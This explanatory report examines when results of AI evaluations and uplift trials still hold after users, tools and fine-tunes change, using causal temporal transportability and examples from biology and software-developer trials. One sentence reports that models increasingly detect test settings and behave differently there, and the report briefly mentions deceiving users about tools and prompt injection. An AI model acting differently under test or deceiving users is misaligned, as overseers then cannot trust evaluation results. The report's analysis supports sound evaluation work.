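# Reusing pre-deployment AI evaluations as users, tools and fine-tunes change: when past results can be carried to a later population

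## Background: why an evaluation result has a date

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or what people can do with its help. Developers run many evaluations before releasing a model, and they, their customers and regulators keep relying on the results after release. By then the model may have different users and new tools, and someone may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on extra data for a particular purpose). Whether the old results still hold is partly a question about cause and effect over time. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, has exact conditions for answering that question.

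Suppose a developer tests a chat model in January on volunteers who have rarely used AI. The model gives them little help with a difficult laboratory task, and the developer releases it. In September, a safety officer at another company cites that finding. By then the model can search the web and run code, its users have had months of practice, and the officer's company has fine-tuned its own copy on laboratory protocols. The January finding may have been sound, but it came from testing a different system with less experienced users.

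That case is invented, but a real trial comes close to it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

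The vendors had already released most of these models, so this was not a pre-deployment test, but its result can go out of date in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model before the trial ended, and the paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title. They warn that novices will probably get better at drawing help out of LLMs, that newer biology systems make fewer errors, and that the result may not fairly estimate what happens once people build tools on top of the models.

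The trial would be hard to repeat for each new model. According to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, it cost \$1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author proposes running such trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, but many release decisions would still rest on a trial of an earlier model.

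### What evaluators measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually as a score on a fixed set of problems. METR notes that on one such test, of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. Active Site's novices could use o3, among other models, but showed no significant gain in completing the core tasks. A score on the test's questions doesn't measure how much the model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

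Safety evaluations measure how a model behaves, particularly how often it does something its developer does not want, such as deceiving a user about which tools it has used. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between testing a model under stress in situations that will rarely occur and finding out which kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release, and how often. Test-writers usually choose prompts because they are difficult or adversarial. This suits the first purpose but not the second, because a 10% failure rate on such prompts does not mean that one conversation in ten will go wrong.

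Some gaps between test and deployment already exist on the day of the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test can give a misleading result.

An uplift trial measures how access to an AI model affects what people achieve. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next. Here, uplift means the effect of access on people's results, whether the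 task is good or harmful, and it can be zero or negative.

### Potential outcomes, effects and the user mix

Uplift trials rest on what statisticians call potential outcomes, which are the results a person would get with the model and without it. Y(z) is the person's outcome under condition z, where z = 1 means with the model and z = 0 means without it. The effect of the model on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a person who did the task with the model did not, at that moment, also do it without. Random assignment still lets us estimate the average effect. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so the results of the group without the model show roughly what the group with the model would have achieved if they had not had it.

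A level is the average outcome under a single condition, and an effect is the difference between two levels. In the Active Site trial, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells in culture, so the effect was about 13.5 percentage points, which fell just short of statistical significance. A safety failure rate is also a level. It describes what happens with the model in use and needs no comparison group.

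The size of an effect can depend on characteristics of the users, tasks or setting. Such a characteristic is called an effect modifier, written X. Experience with AI is an obvious candidate. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. One expected little uplift for a complete novice but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning the tools.

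The evidence on whether experienced users benefit more from AI is only suggestive. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, found that users who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 4 points higher after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. But Claude itself judged success, and people who found it unhelpful may have left before six months. The comparison also had no group working without Claude, so it can't show whether Claude helped experienced users more or whether they would have done better anyway. Hong and colleagues did have a control group and found no sign that prior LLM experience changed the effect of LLM access on cell culture performance, though a trial of 153 people could easily miss such a difference.

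The user mix is the distribution of effect modifiers among the people using the model at a given date. When this mix changes, the average effect can change even if no one's response to the model does. Suppose access to the model raises the success rate of beginners by 2 percentage points and that of practised users by 12. If practised users make up 20% of participants in a trial, the average effect is 4 points. If they later make up 60% of the population, the average rises to 8 points.

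A quantity is identified when the observable data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. This is separate from precision. The Active Site result was imprecise, since the ratio of the two groups' completion rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial a hundred times larger would have narrowed that range a great deal but still left the effect in late 2026 open, because its records would be equally consistent with the effect staying the same and with a year of practice doubling it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, state the general rule that when incompatible accounts imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot settle which is true. Carrying a result forward in time therefore requires an assumption about what stays the same.

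### What can change after the test

The mix of people using a model can change quickly. Anthropic reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on its consumer service, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Winter holidays caused part of the fall in coursework, and an influx of more casual users also contributed. A test built on November's conversations would have given coursework too much weight by February, though some of that error might have disappeared when term began.

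**What the deployed system is.** Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the safeguards and any fine-tuning. Any of these can change while the product's name stays the same. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had planned a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install software. The same model then began to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. In the Active Site trial, the tested and deployed systems differed from the start, because the trial's LLMs ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Its result therefore describes a less guarded system than one with those filters switched on.

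Larger changes come from new products. Anthropic (2026) notes that a year before its June report, most use of Claude was conversational, whereas sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Results can also change while the model version stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than they changed when a new model replaced it. They caution that updates to the system prompt complicate this comparison, which is a reason to record the whole system and the date.

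People, including attackers, adapt to a model after its release. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that in 2025 adversaries injected malicious prompts into the AI tools of more than ninety organisations. Before release, a developer can test only for the attacks it knows of or can think of. The comparison condition in an uplift trial also changes. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search engines to keep their internet group free of AI. As AI spreads into ordinary software, the meaning of "without the model" changes, so the measured effect can shrink or grow even if the model stays the same.

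Two experiments on software developers show how hard it is to separate these changes. In early 2025 METR (2026) found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. It began a second experiment that August with newer tools and, among others, ten of the original programmers, whose tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. The tools had changed, and the programmers had had more time to learn them. Developers had also become less willing to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those in the second experiment said they were holding back some tasks for this reason. METR thinks this makes the estimated speedup too small, and it calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much has changed. The margins of error are also wide enough to overlap, from 2% to 39% longer in the first experiment and from 38% shorter to 9% longer in the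 second. Still, METR believes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than its first study had found, and anyone who kept quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI and programmers was probably wrong within a year.

These changes call for different remedies. If only the user mix has changed, and the old test recorded the characteristics that matter, an evaluator can reweight the old results to match the new users. A change to the deployed system alters the condition z, so the old data may contain no observations of the system now in use. When the world changes in response, people with the same recorded characteristics may get different results from the same system, and an evaluator may be unable to detect this from the old data.

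### Where the theory comes from

The formal treatment comes from epidemiology and policy evaluation, where researchers have long asked whether a treatment effect found in a trial would hold in a different population, usually one in another place at about the same time. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024) extends the question to later dates, with COVID-19 as its working example. Suppose researchers have estimated how much the restrictions of spring 2020 reduced deaths in each American state. The same restrictions might have a different effect in a second wave, because the number of infections and people's willingness to comply had changed, partly as a result of the first round of restrictions.

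Forastiere and colleagues observe that policymakers usually assume, informally, that an effect will be similar at a later date. The paper replaces this assumption with explicit conditions. The central one, temporal transportability, is that units with the same measured characteristics have the same distribution of potential outcomes at both dates. Applying an effect estimate to a later date is harder than applying it to another place, because researchers cannot yet measure the future population's characteristics and have to forecast them or posit a scenario.

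Forastiere and colleagues do not discuss AI, and applying their conditions to AI evaluations is new to this report. The closest existing work is probably *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which offers statistical corrections for AI evaluations whose raters or test cases differ from the population of interest. It deals with ratings of a model's output, whereas the COVID-19 problem concerns the effect of an intervention at a future date.

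The theory fits AI evaluations imperfectly. First, the COVID-19 example follows the same states throughout, but most later users of an AI model did not take part in the test, so an AI result has to be carried to a different population as well as a later date. Second, the theory assumes that the future intervention is the same as the past one. A government can at least try to reissue last spring's restrictions word for word, but the user of a commercial AI model often cannot get last spring's system back.

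## What is being carried forward: failure rates, scores and uplift

People who reuse an old evaluation carry forward either a level, such as a failure rate or benchmark score (the average of Y(1)), or an effect, such as uplift (the average of Y(1) − Y(0)). Different events make levels and effects outdated, so an old trial may still give the right level but the wrong uplift, or the reverse.

### Levels and effects

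For a failure rate, Y is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, so the average of Y(1) is the share of failures. That share depends on what the evaluator counts, such as conversations or users. Suppose one heavy user has 90 conversations with a chat model and ten light users have one each, and the model fails in every light user's conversation but never in the heavy user's. It fails in 10% of conversations, but ten of the eleven users see a failure. If the heavy user then has twice as many conversations, the rate per conversation falls to about 5%, although the same ten users still see a failure.

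A benchmark score averages over a fixed set of problems and involves no users. This makes models easy to compare, because each can attempt the same problems afresh. A person who has finished a task with one model, however, is no longer a beginner when they repeat it with another. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers would have to recruit a new group of participants when reviewers ask for results with another model.

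Measuring a model's effect, unlike measuring its failure rate, requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose a model gives bad medical advice in 2% of conversations. A hospital planning for errors needs only that rate. A regulator who wants to know whether the model has made patients worse off also needs to know how often they would have found bad advice without it. If a web search would have misled them in 5% of the same cases, the model has reduced bad advice by 3 percentage points.

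The invented success rates below show how a level and an uplift can come apart after a trial.

| | With the tested model | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| January trial | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| September, if free AI tools have spread | 52% | 45% | 7 points |
| September, if the tasks have become harder | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

If free tools spread, the January level is off by 2 points and the January uplift by 13. If the tasks become harder, the uplift still holds, but the level is off by 15 points.

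Researchers also express effects as ratios, and a ratio and a difference lead to different forecasts from the same trial. In January the model raised the success rate by 20 points, or by a factor of 1.67. Suppose the success rate without the model has since risen to 45%. Adding 20 points gives a forecast of 65% with the model, and multiplying by 1.67 gives 75%. If the rise came from free AI tools, both forecasts could be far too high, since people who already have one AI tool may gain little from a second.

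*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One study of 57 novices found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, and another reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for the model Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. A success-rate ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 1% to about 2.5% or from 20% to about 51%. A later reader can't tell which without the success rate in at least one group.

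### A comparison condition that moves

People in the Y(0) condition still have tools other than the AI being tested. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that participants always have some technology, and that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Some studies limit the comparison group to web search, while others give it human experts or different software. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control condition, which is the comparison group within one trial, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across trials or over time. Even if a trial's control condition is sound, the baseline it provides can be outdated a year later.

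It is also hard to keep AI out of the control group. People in a drug trial can rarely get the drug unless the researchers give it to them, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose access raises success by 20 percentage points, and a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits equally. The control group's success rate rises by 4 points, so the measured uplift falls to 16 points.

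One way around this is to give everyone AI and compare a new model with an older one. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant either the newer model, Fable 5, or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This result measures the effect of upgrading from one model to the other, and it leaves open how much Fable 5 would help someone who would otherwise have no AI.

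An evaluator can add the gains from successive upgrades, but only if they refer to the same people, tasks and date. If an old model raises success from 30% to 45% and a new one raises it from 45% to 52%, the new model's effect relative to no AI is 15 + 7 = 22 percentage points. Trials run in different years rarely meet that condition. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide the total gain over no AI. Five releases that each add 8 points add 40 in total, though no single trial found a large uplift. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

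The right reference point depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model may want to know what the model adds to the tools people already have. A government preparing for misuse has more reason to care about the overall success rate, since 52% of people succeeding is just as dangerous even if 45% could have succeeded without the model.

### The effect at a future date

Forastiere and colleagues define the effect of an intervention at a future date as

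$$\text{ATT}_F = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_F|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}_F}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{i,T+F}(1)\mid X_{i0}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{i,T+F}(0)\mid X_{i0}\big]\Big)$$

ATT means "average treatment effect on the treated", and F marks the future version. Each i is a unit, such as an American state in the COVID-19 example. $\mathcal{I}_F$ is the set of units that would receive the intervention at the future date, and $|\mathcal{I}_F|$ is the number of them. $X_{i0}$ is the unit's characteristics that do not change over time, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an expected value. The formula takes each unit's expected outcome at date T+F with the intervention, subtracts its expected outcome without it, and averages the differences.

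The corresponding formula for the past date S also uses characteristics that change, such as the number of infections, measured just before the intervention. Nobody has measured these for T+F, so the future formula averages over the values they might take. At date S, researchers also saw what happened in the states that had the intervention, so they had to infer only what would have happened there without it. For T+F, they have to infer outcomes both with and without the intervention.

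Forecasting uplift therefore requires estimating both terms of the formula. A failure rate depends only on the term with Y(1), so forecasting it takes fewer assumptions. In particular, it doesn't require guessing which other AI tools people without the model will use.

Suppose a law firm gives an AI model to a random half of its staff for January 2026 and measures both groups' work that month. $\text{ATT}_F$ is the difference that access in January 2027 would make to the firm's work in January 2027. It is easy to confuse with two other quantities. One is the long-run effect of the access already given, such as whether the staff who had the model in January 2026 still work faster a year later. The firm can find this by measuring the same two groups again. The other is the effect the model would have had in another place at the original date, such as at a sister firm in January 2026.

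The answers can differ widely. Staff who had the model in 2026 may still draft faster a year later because they built good templates with it. If everyone at the firm has a similar assistant by then, access to the original model might add nothing. The long-run effect would then be positive, and $\text{ATT}_F$ would be zero.

One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that uplift studies often measure how well people use AI for a task now, when the safety question is how well they would do after a few years to get better at using it.

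### Users who come and go

Unlike the states in the COVID-19 example, the users of an AI model come and go. If each person is a unit, there are no earlier observations for most of the units at T+F.

The solution is to use units that can stay in the data while the people in them change, such as a seat (one licence at a customer organisation), a customer or a country. For a seat, Y(1) is then the outcome with the model, whoever occupies the seat. The occupant's experience becomes a changing characteristic of the seat, like the number of infections in a state. If a firm replaces its novices with practised users, the seats stay the same but their characteristics change, and g-computation can average over the new mix.

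This works only if two occupants with the same recorded characteristics are interchangeable. Forastiere and colleagues make the equivalent assumption that states with the same characteristics have the same distribution of potential outcomes. The assumption is stronger for seats, because a new employee differs from the last one in many ways that licence records don't show.

If each seat is a unit, an evaluator can record each person's experience accurately, but colleagues share prompts and finished work, so one person's access can change another's result. The formulas assume that this does not happen between units. Forastiere and colleagues use states as units partly because few people travelled between them in spring 2020, so restrictions in one state probably had little effect on infections in another. If each unit is a whole customer or country, most sharing happens inside it, but there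 are fewer units and their averages can mislead. Two firms may both average one year of AI experience even if everyone at the first has one year, while half the staff at the second have two years and half have none.

Fixed units don't solve the problem of growth, because customers who sign up after S were not in the sample. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* gives formulas for later observations of the same population and leaves the extension to a different population to others. A developer whose customer base has doubled must also assume that new customers respond like old ones with the same characteristics.

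### How researchers run uplift trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines that together describe a fairly standard experiment. Researchers choose one primary outcome in advance. They measure participants' experience with AI and skill at the task, then randomly assign people to conditions within groups of similar experience. Both conditions use the same interface apart from the AI, and graders do not know which condition each participant was in. Researchers also keep the same model version throughout the trial and log who actually uses the AI. Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves studies, though most of the guidelines come from fields with long experience of trials.

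The guidelines recommend comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. This preserves the benefit of randomization, but it makes the result depend on how many people with access used the AI. Suppose using it raises success by 20 percentage points and 60% of those with access use it. Access then raises the group's success rate by 12 points. If 90% of people with access use it a year later and gain as much, access raises the rate by 18 points. A later reader can make this correction if the trial logged actual use.

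*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) is a small study that shows the design in its simplest form. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, who had no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. Five, chosen at random, had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Participants who got stuck could then get brief help from an expert and try again. After two attempts, four with AI and three without had finished.

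The uplift was 40 percentage points on the first attempt, or 20 if a second attempt counts. The difference could also be due to chance. If AI had made no difference, a random split would still have put at least three of the four first-attempt successes in the AI group about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results. They also note that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most of the control group eventually succeeded. That group's final success rate was 60%, so AI could have added at most 40 points.

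### METR's trials with software developers

METR's work with programmers is the clearest case of researchers trying to measure the same effect twice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the first trial, which found the 19% slowdown. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds, so every developer worked under both conditions.

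METR defined the effect as the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus 1. A value of 0.19 means that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, so users' impressions can't reliably replace a control group.

The exact definitions of the two conditions matter to anyone who reuses the result. In the "allowed" condition, developers could choose not to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help. The "disallowed" condition ruled out generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but permitted search engines, some of which already used AI in the background. As search engines add more AI, the same rule lets developers use more of it.

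*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second trial, which covered more than 800 tasks. Besides the ten returning developers, the trial had 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI (plausibly between 15% less and 9% more), compared with 18% less for the returning developers.

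More developers also refused to take part, which METR attributes mainly to higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50. The tasks that participants withheld could greatly distort the estimate. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% for 60% of them and by half for the other 40%. The true saving is 26%, but if developers withhold every task in the second group, the estimate is 10%.

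The rule for the no-AI condition stayed much the same, but developers followed it differently. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Measurements of task time also became less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster therefore does not measure how much the tools improved. Even among the ten returning developers, the tasks, pay and developers' experience had changed along with the tools, and nobody knows how the six who did not return would have done. METR's conclusion that AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 is based largely on conversations with participants.

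METR listed several ways to redesign the experiment, including running shorter and better-paid trials, assigning each developer to a single condition, and giving everyone the same task. Its November 2026 pilot used a fixed task, so participants could not choose what to submit. The pilot also used an older model as the baseline instead of no AI, so its 1.8-fold speed-up does not update the 2025 figure.

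### What a trial must record for later use

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting a result that covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison condition and the study period. Later readers can use these details to judge when the result may no longer apply, but not to correct it. To correct it, they need the outcome level in each condition, separately for each kind of user, because they can't reweight a single average effect of 4 points for a population with more practised users.

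Few trials are large enough to estimate those group results precisely. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself. Researchers can still record the characteristics before assignment and publish anonymous data for each participant, so that others can pool several trials or examine a characteristic that nobody thought important at the time. METR released the data from both of its trials, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis, has already used the later set to look for differences in the effect.

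The record should describe the comparison condition as carefully as the AI condition. For the AI condition, it should list every part of the deployed system and the date of each session, in case the provider changes something without notice. For the comparison group, it should list the AI tools that people could access and any they used against the rules. METR's second trial gives reason to also record who declined to take part, which tasks participants held back, and how much they were paid.

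Researchers who run trials on dangerous subjects cannot publish everything, but they often leave out details that would be harmless. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from a model card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or an intensive planning exercise. Without such details, readers don't know what outcome was measured, so they cannot say what it would be a year later.

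## The formula for one future date

If a trial records success rates separately for each kind of user, an evaluator can forecast the result for a later mix of users by weighting each rate by that group's later share. Suppose a firm gives an AI model to a random half of its seats in January and finds the following (invented) success rates on its usual tasks.

| Occupant of the seat | With the model | Without it | Uplift |
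|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced user | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Newcomer | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Newcomers hold 20% of the seats in January. Average success with the model is therefore 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68%, and without it 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52%, so the uplift is 16 points. By September newcomers hold 65% of the seats. If each group still performs as it did, success with the model falls to 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 60 = 63.5% and success without it falls to 34%, so the uplift rises to 29.5 points. A manager who saw only the success rate with the model might think the model had become slightly worse, even though the uplift had nearly doubled.

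This calculation is an example of g-computation, which estimates outcomes within each group and then averages them over the distribution of groups in the population of interest. It assumes that each group still performs as it did, an assumption that Forastiere and colleagues state as a formal condition.

### Temporal transportability

Imagine a single file with the January and September records of every seat, including the September outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Each record has a label A for its date, which is either S (January) or T+F (September). $Y_i(z)$ is seat i's potential outcome at the labelled date, and $X_i$ describes its occupant at that date. As before, $X_{i0}$ holds the seat's fixed characteristics, such as its department. Temporal transportability, which is Assumption 2 in the paper, is the condition

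$$Y_i(z) \perp A_i \mid X_i, X_{i0}$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". Once we know the characteristics, also knowing the date doesn't help us predict the outcome. In the example, a newcomer in September has the same chance of success as a newcomer in January, 60% with the model and 20% without it, though the number of newcomers can change.

The assumption applies separately to the conditions with and without the model, so it can fail for just one of them. For example, the spread of free AI tools could raise the success rate only in the condition without the model. The January data can't reveal such a failure, because detecting it requires comparing January's outcomes with outcomes that don't exist yet.

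Forastiere and colleagues also allow the label to take more than two values, such as one for each month in the firm's records. An evaluator can then estimate success without the model from all the months in which nobody had it, as well as from January's control group. This gives more data, but it requires newcomers to have had the same chance of success without the model in all those months. The evaluator can check this part of the assumption. If newcomers' success without the model rose gradually throughout last year, the evaluator should not pool the months and has reason to doubt that the January figure will hold in September.

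### From the future outcome to the trial's records

Proposition 1 in the paper expresses an unobservable future average in terms of trial results. The four-step derivation below omits $X_{i0}$ for brevity, so it applies to seats with the same fixed characteristics.

The future average is the average within each group, weighted by the group's future share, $f_{T+F}(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{T+F}(z)] = \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y_{T+F}(z)\mid X_{T+F}=x]\, f_{T+F}(x)$$

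This is arithmetic and needs no assumption. Temporal transportability then lets us replace each group's future average with its past one:

$$= \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y_{S}(z)\mid X_{S}=x]\, f_{T+F}(x)$$

For this to make sense, every group expected in September must have existed in January. The average in this line still covers everyone in the group, including people who did not receive condition z. Ignorability, the assumption that who received the model is unrelated to potential outcomes within each group, lets us use only the people who did receive z:

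$$= \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y_{S}(z)\mid Z_S=z, X_{S}=x]\, f_{T+F}(x)$$

Here $Z_S$ is the condition that a seat actually received. Positivity guarantees that each group contains some seats with the model and some without. Finally, by consistency, the potential outcome of a seat that received z is the outcome that the researchers observed:

$$= \sum_x \mathbb{E}[Y_{S}^{obs}\mid Z_S=z, X_{S}=x]\, f_{T+F}(x)$$

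The formula gives the 63.5% when z = 1 and the 34% when z = 0. Its derivation assumes that z means the same thing at both dates. That assumption fails if the firm has changed the model's tools or fine-tuned the model in between.

The shares must describe the seats that would have the model in September. If the firm plans to give the model only to newcomers, the right forecast is their 60% success rate and 40-point uplift. If the mix among those seats is the same as in January, the formula returns the January result. Anyone who quotes an old result unchanged therefore assumes that the mix has stayed the same or makes no difference.

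As printed, Proposition 1 lists temporal transportability, consistency and positivity, but it omits ignorability, which the third step needs. The appendix doesn't resolve this, because it proves only Propositions 3 to 5. A summary table also omits ignorability from the assumptions for future effects. Most likely, Forastiere and colleagues took it for granted. They introduce the forecast by supposing that researchers have already estimated the past effect, and their method for estimating that effect assumes ignorability. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019), which carries results from medical trials to new populations, lists ignorability as a separate condition, which randomization is expected to satisfy.

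The omission is harmless in a randomized trial, but it can badly mislead someone who applies the formula to ordinary usage logs. Suppose half the newcomers are quick learners, who succeed 80% of the time with the model and 35% without it. The other half succeed 40% of the time with it and 5% without it, so the averages are still 60% and 20%. The firm lets newcomers choose whether to use the model, and only the quick learners do. In the logs, newcomers succeed 80% of the time with the model and 5% without it. If quick learners are still half of the newcomers in September, all three printed conditions hold, but the formula forecasts an uplift of about 52 points when the true figure is 29.5.

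**Groups missing from the trial.** The positivity condition in Proposition 1 covers only the kinds of seat that existed at date S. *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* adds the condition that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. In Proposition 2, Forastiere and colleagues forecast the user mix and impose a similar condition, that the predicted histories resemble ones already observed. Those observed histories can come from any point in the observation period, so a group that the firm employed last year but not in January would meet this condition and still have no trial result.

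Suppose that in September contractors, whom the trial did not include, hold 10% of the seats, experienced users 35% and newcomers 55%. The contractors' success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with the model could be from 57.5% to 67.5%, and the uplift from 15.5 to 35.5 points. To narrow these ranges, the evaluator has to make an assumption about how contractors resemble the other groups. Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, note that a statistical model can fill such a gap if outcomes vary smoothly between groups, and that the gap is not a problem if the characteristic that sets the missing group apart does not modify the effect.

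### Which characteristics matter

The formula doesn't require recording everything about a user. With two groups, the change in an average equals the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups' averages. Newcomers' share of seats rises by 45 percentage points. Their success with the model is 10 points lower than experienced users', so the level changes by 0.45 × (−10) = −4.5 points. Their uplift is 30 points higher, so the average uplift rises by 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 points.

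If either number in the multiplication is zero, the average does not change. An evaluator can therefore ignore a characteristic that becomes more common but doesn't affect the outcome, or one that strongly affects the outcome but is as common as before. The evaluator still needs to consider combinations of characteristics. For example, if each department keeps the same number of seats but newcomers gather in the one where the model helps them most, the average uplift will rise by more than one would expect from the newcomers' overall share.

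An effect usually depends on fewer characteristics than a level does. When tasks became harder in the earlier example, both success rates fell equally, so an evaluator forecasting only the uplift could have ignored task difficulty. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. Among the characteristics whose frequency has changed in the new population, researchers need to adjust only for those that modify the effect if they are carrying over a difference, but for all those that predict the outcome if they are carrying over the levels.

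The transportability assumption can be weaker too. For a difference, it is enough that the average effect within each group is the same at both dates, even if the group's success rates have changed. Assumption 2 is stronger because it requires the whole distribution of outcomes to match under each condition.

### Differences and ratios

Whether a characteristic modifies an effect depends on how the evaluator expresses the effect, for example as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the model raises success from 40% to 60% on ordinary tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. Difficulty does not modify the difference, which is 20 points on both, but it does modify the ratio, which is 1.5 on ordinary tasks and 2 on hard ones. If the model has an effect and two groups have different success rates without it, the difference, the ratio or both must vary between the groups.

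Sometimes the ratio is more stable than the difference. Colnet and colleagues give the example of drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 patients in a lower-risk group had a stroke within five years, compared with 200 in 1,000 in a higher-risk group. The drugs multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, which meant 6 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients in the first group and 80 fewer in the second. A doctor whose patients had a different mix of risks could reuse the ratio but would have to recalculate the difference.

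The best choice depends on how the intervention works. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette. One round kills a sixth of the players who would otherwise have lived, so it multiplies the survival rate by five-sixths, however healthy or ill the players were. An AI model might similarly turn a fixed share of would-be failures into successes. In the earlier example, the model raised success from 30% to 50%, so it cut failures from 70% to 50%, a reduction of two-sevenths. If success without the model later rises to 45%, applying the same reduction gives a forecast of 61% with it, compared with 65% from adding 20 points and 75% from multiplying by 1.67. The trial's overall averages fit all three accounts equally well, so the evaluator has to choose on other grounds, such as how the effect varied between groups or what the model did for the people who used it.

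Ratios are also harder to average. In the seats example, the model triples newcomers' success rate and multiplies experienced users' rate by 1.17. Weighting these ratios by September's shares of seats gives 2.36, but the correct ratio is 63.5 / 34, or 1.87. Colnet and colleagues show that the right weight for each group is its share of the successes that would occur without the model. In September newcomers would account for 13 of every 34 such successes, so their ratio gets a weight of 38%, although they hold 65% of the seats. An evaluator who reuses group ratios therefore has to forecast how well each group would do without the model, which requires many of the assumptions that using ratios would otherwise avoid.

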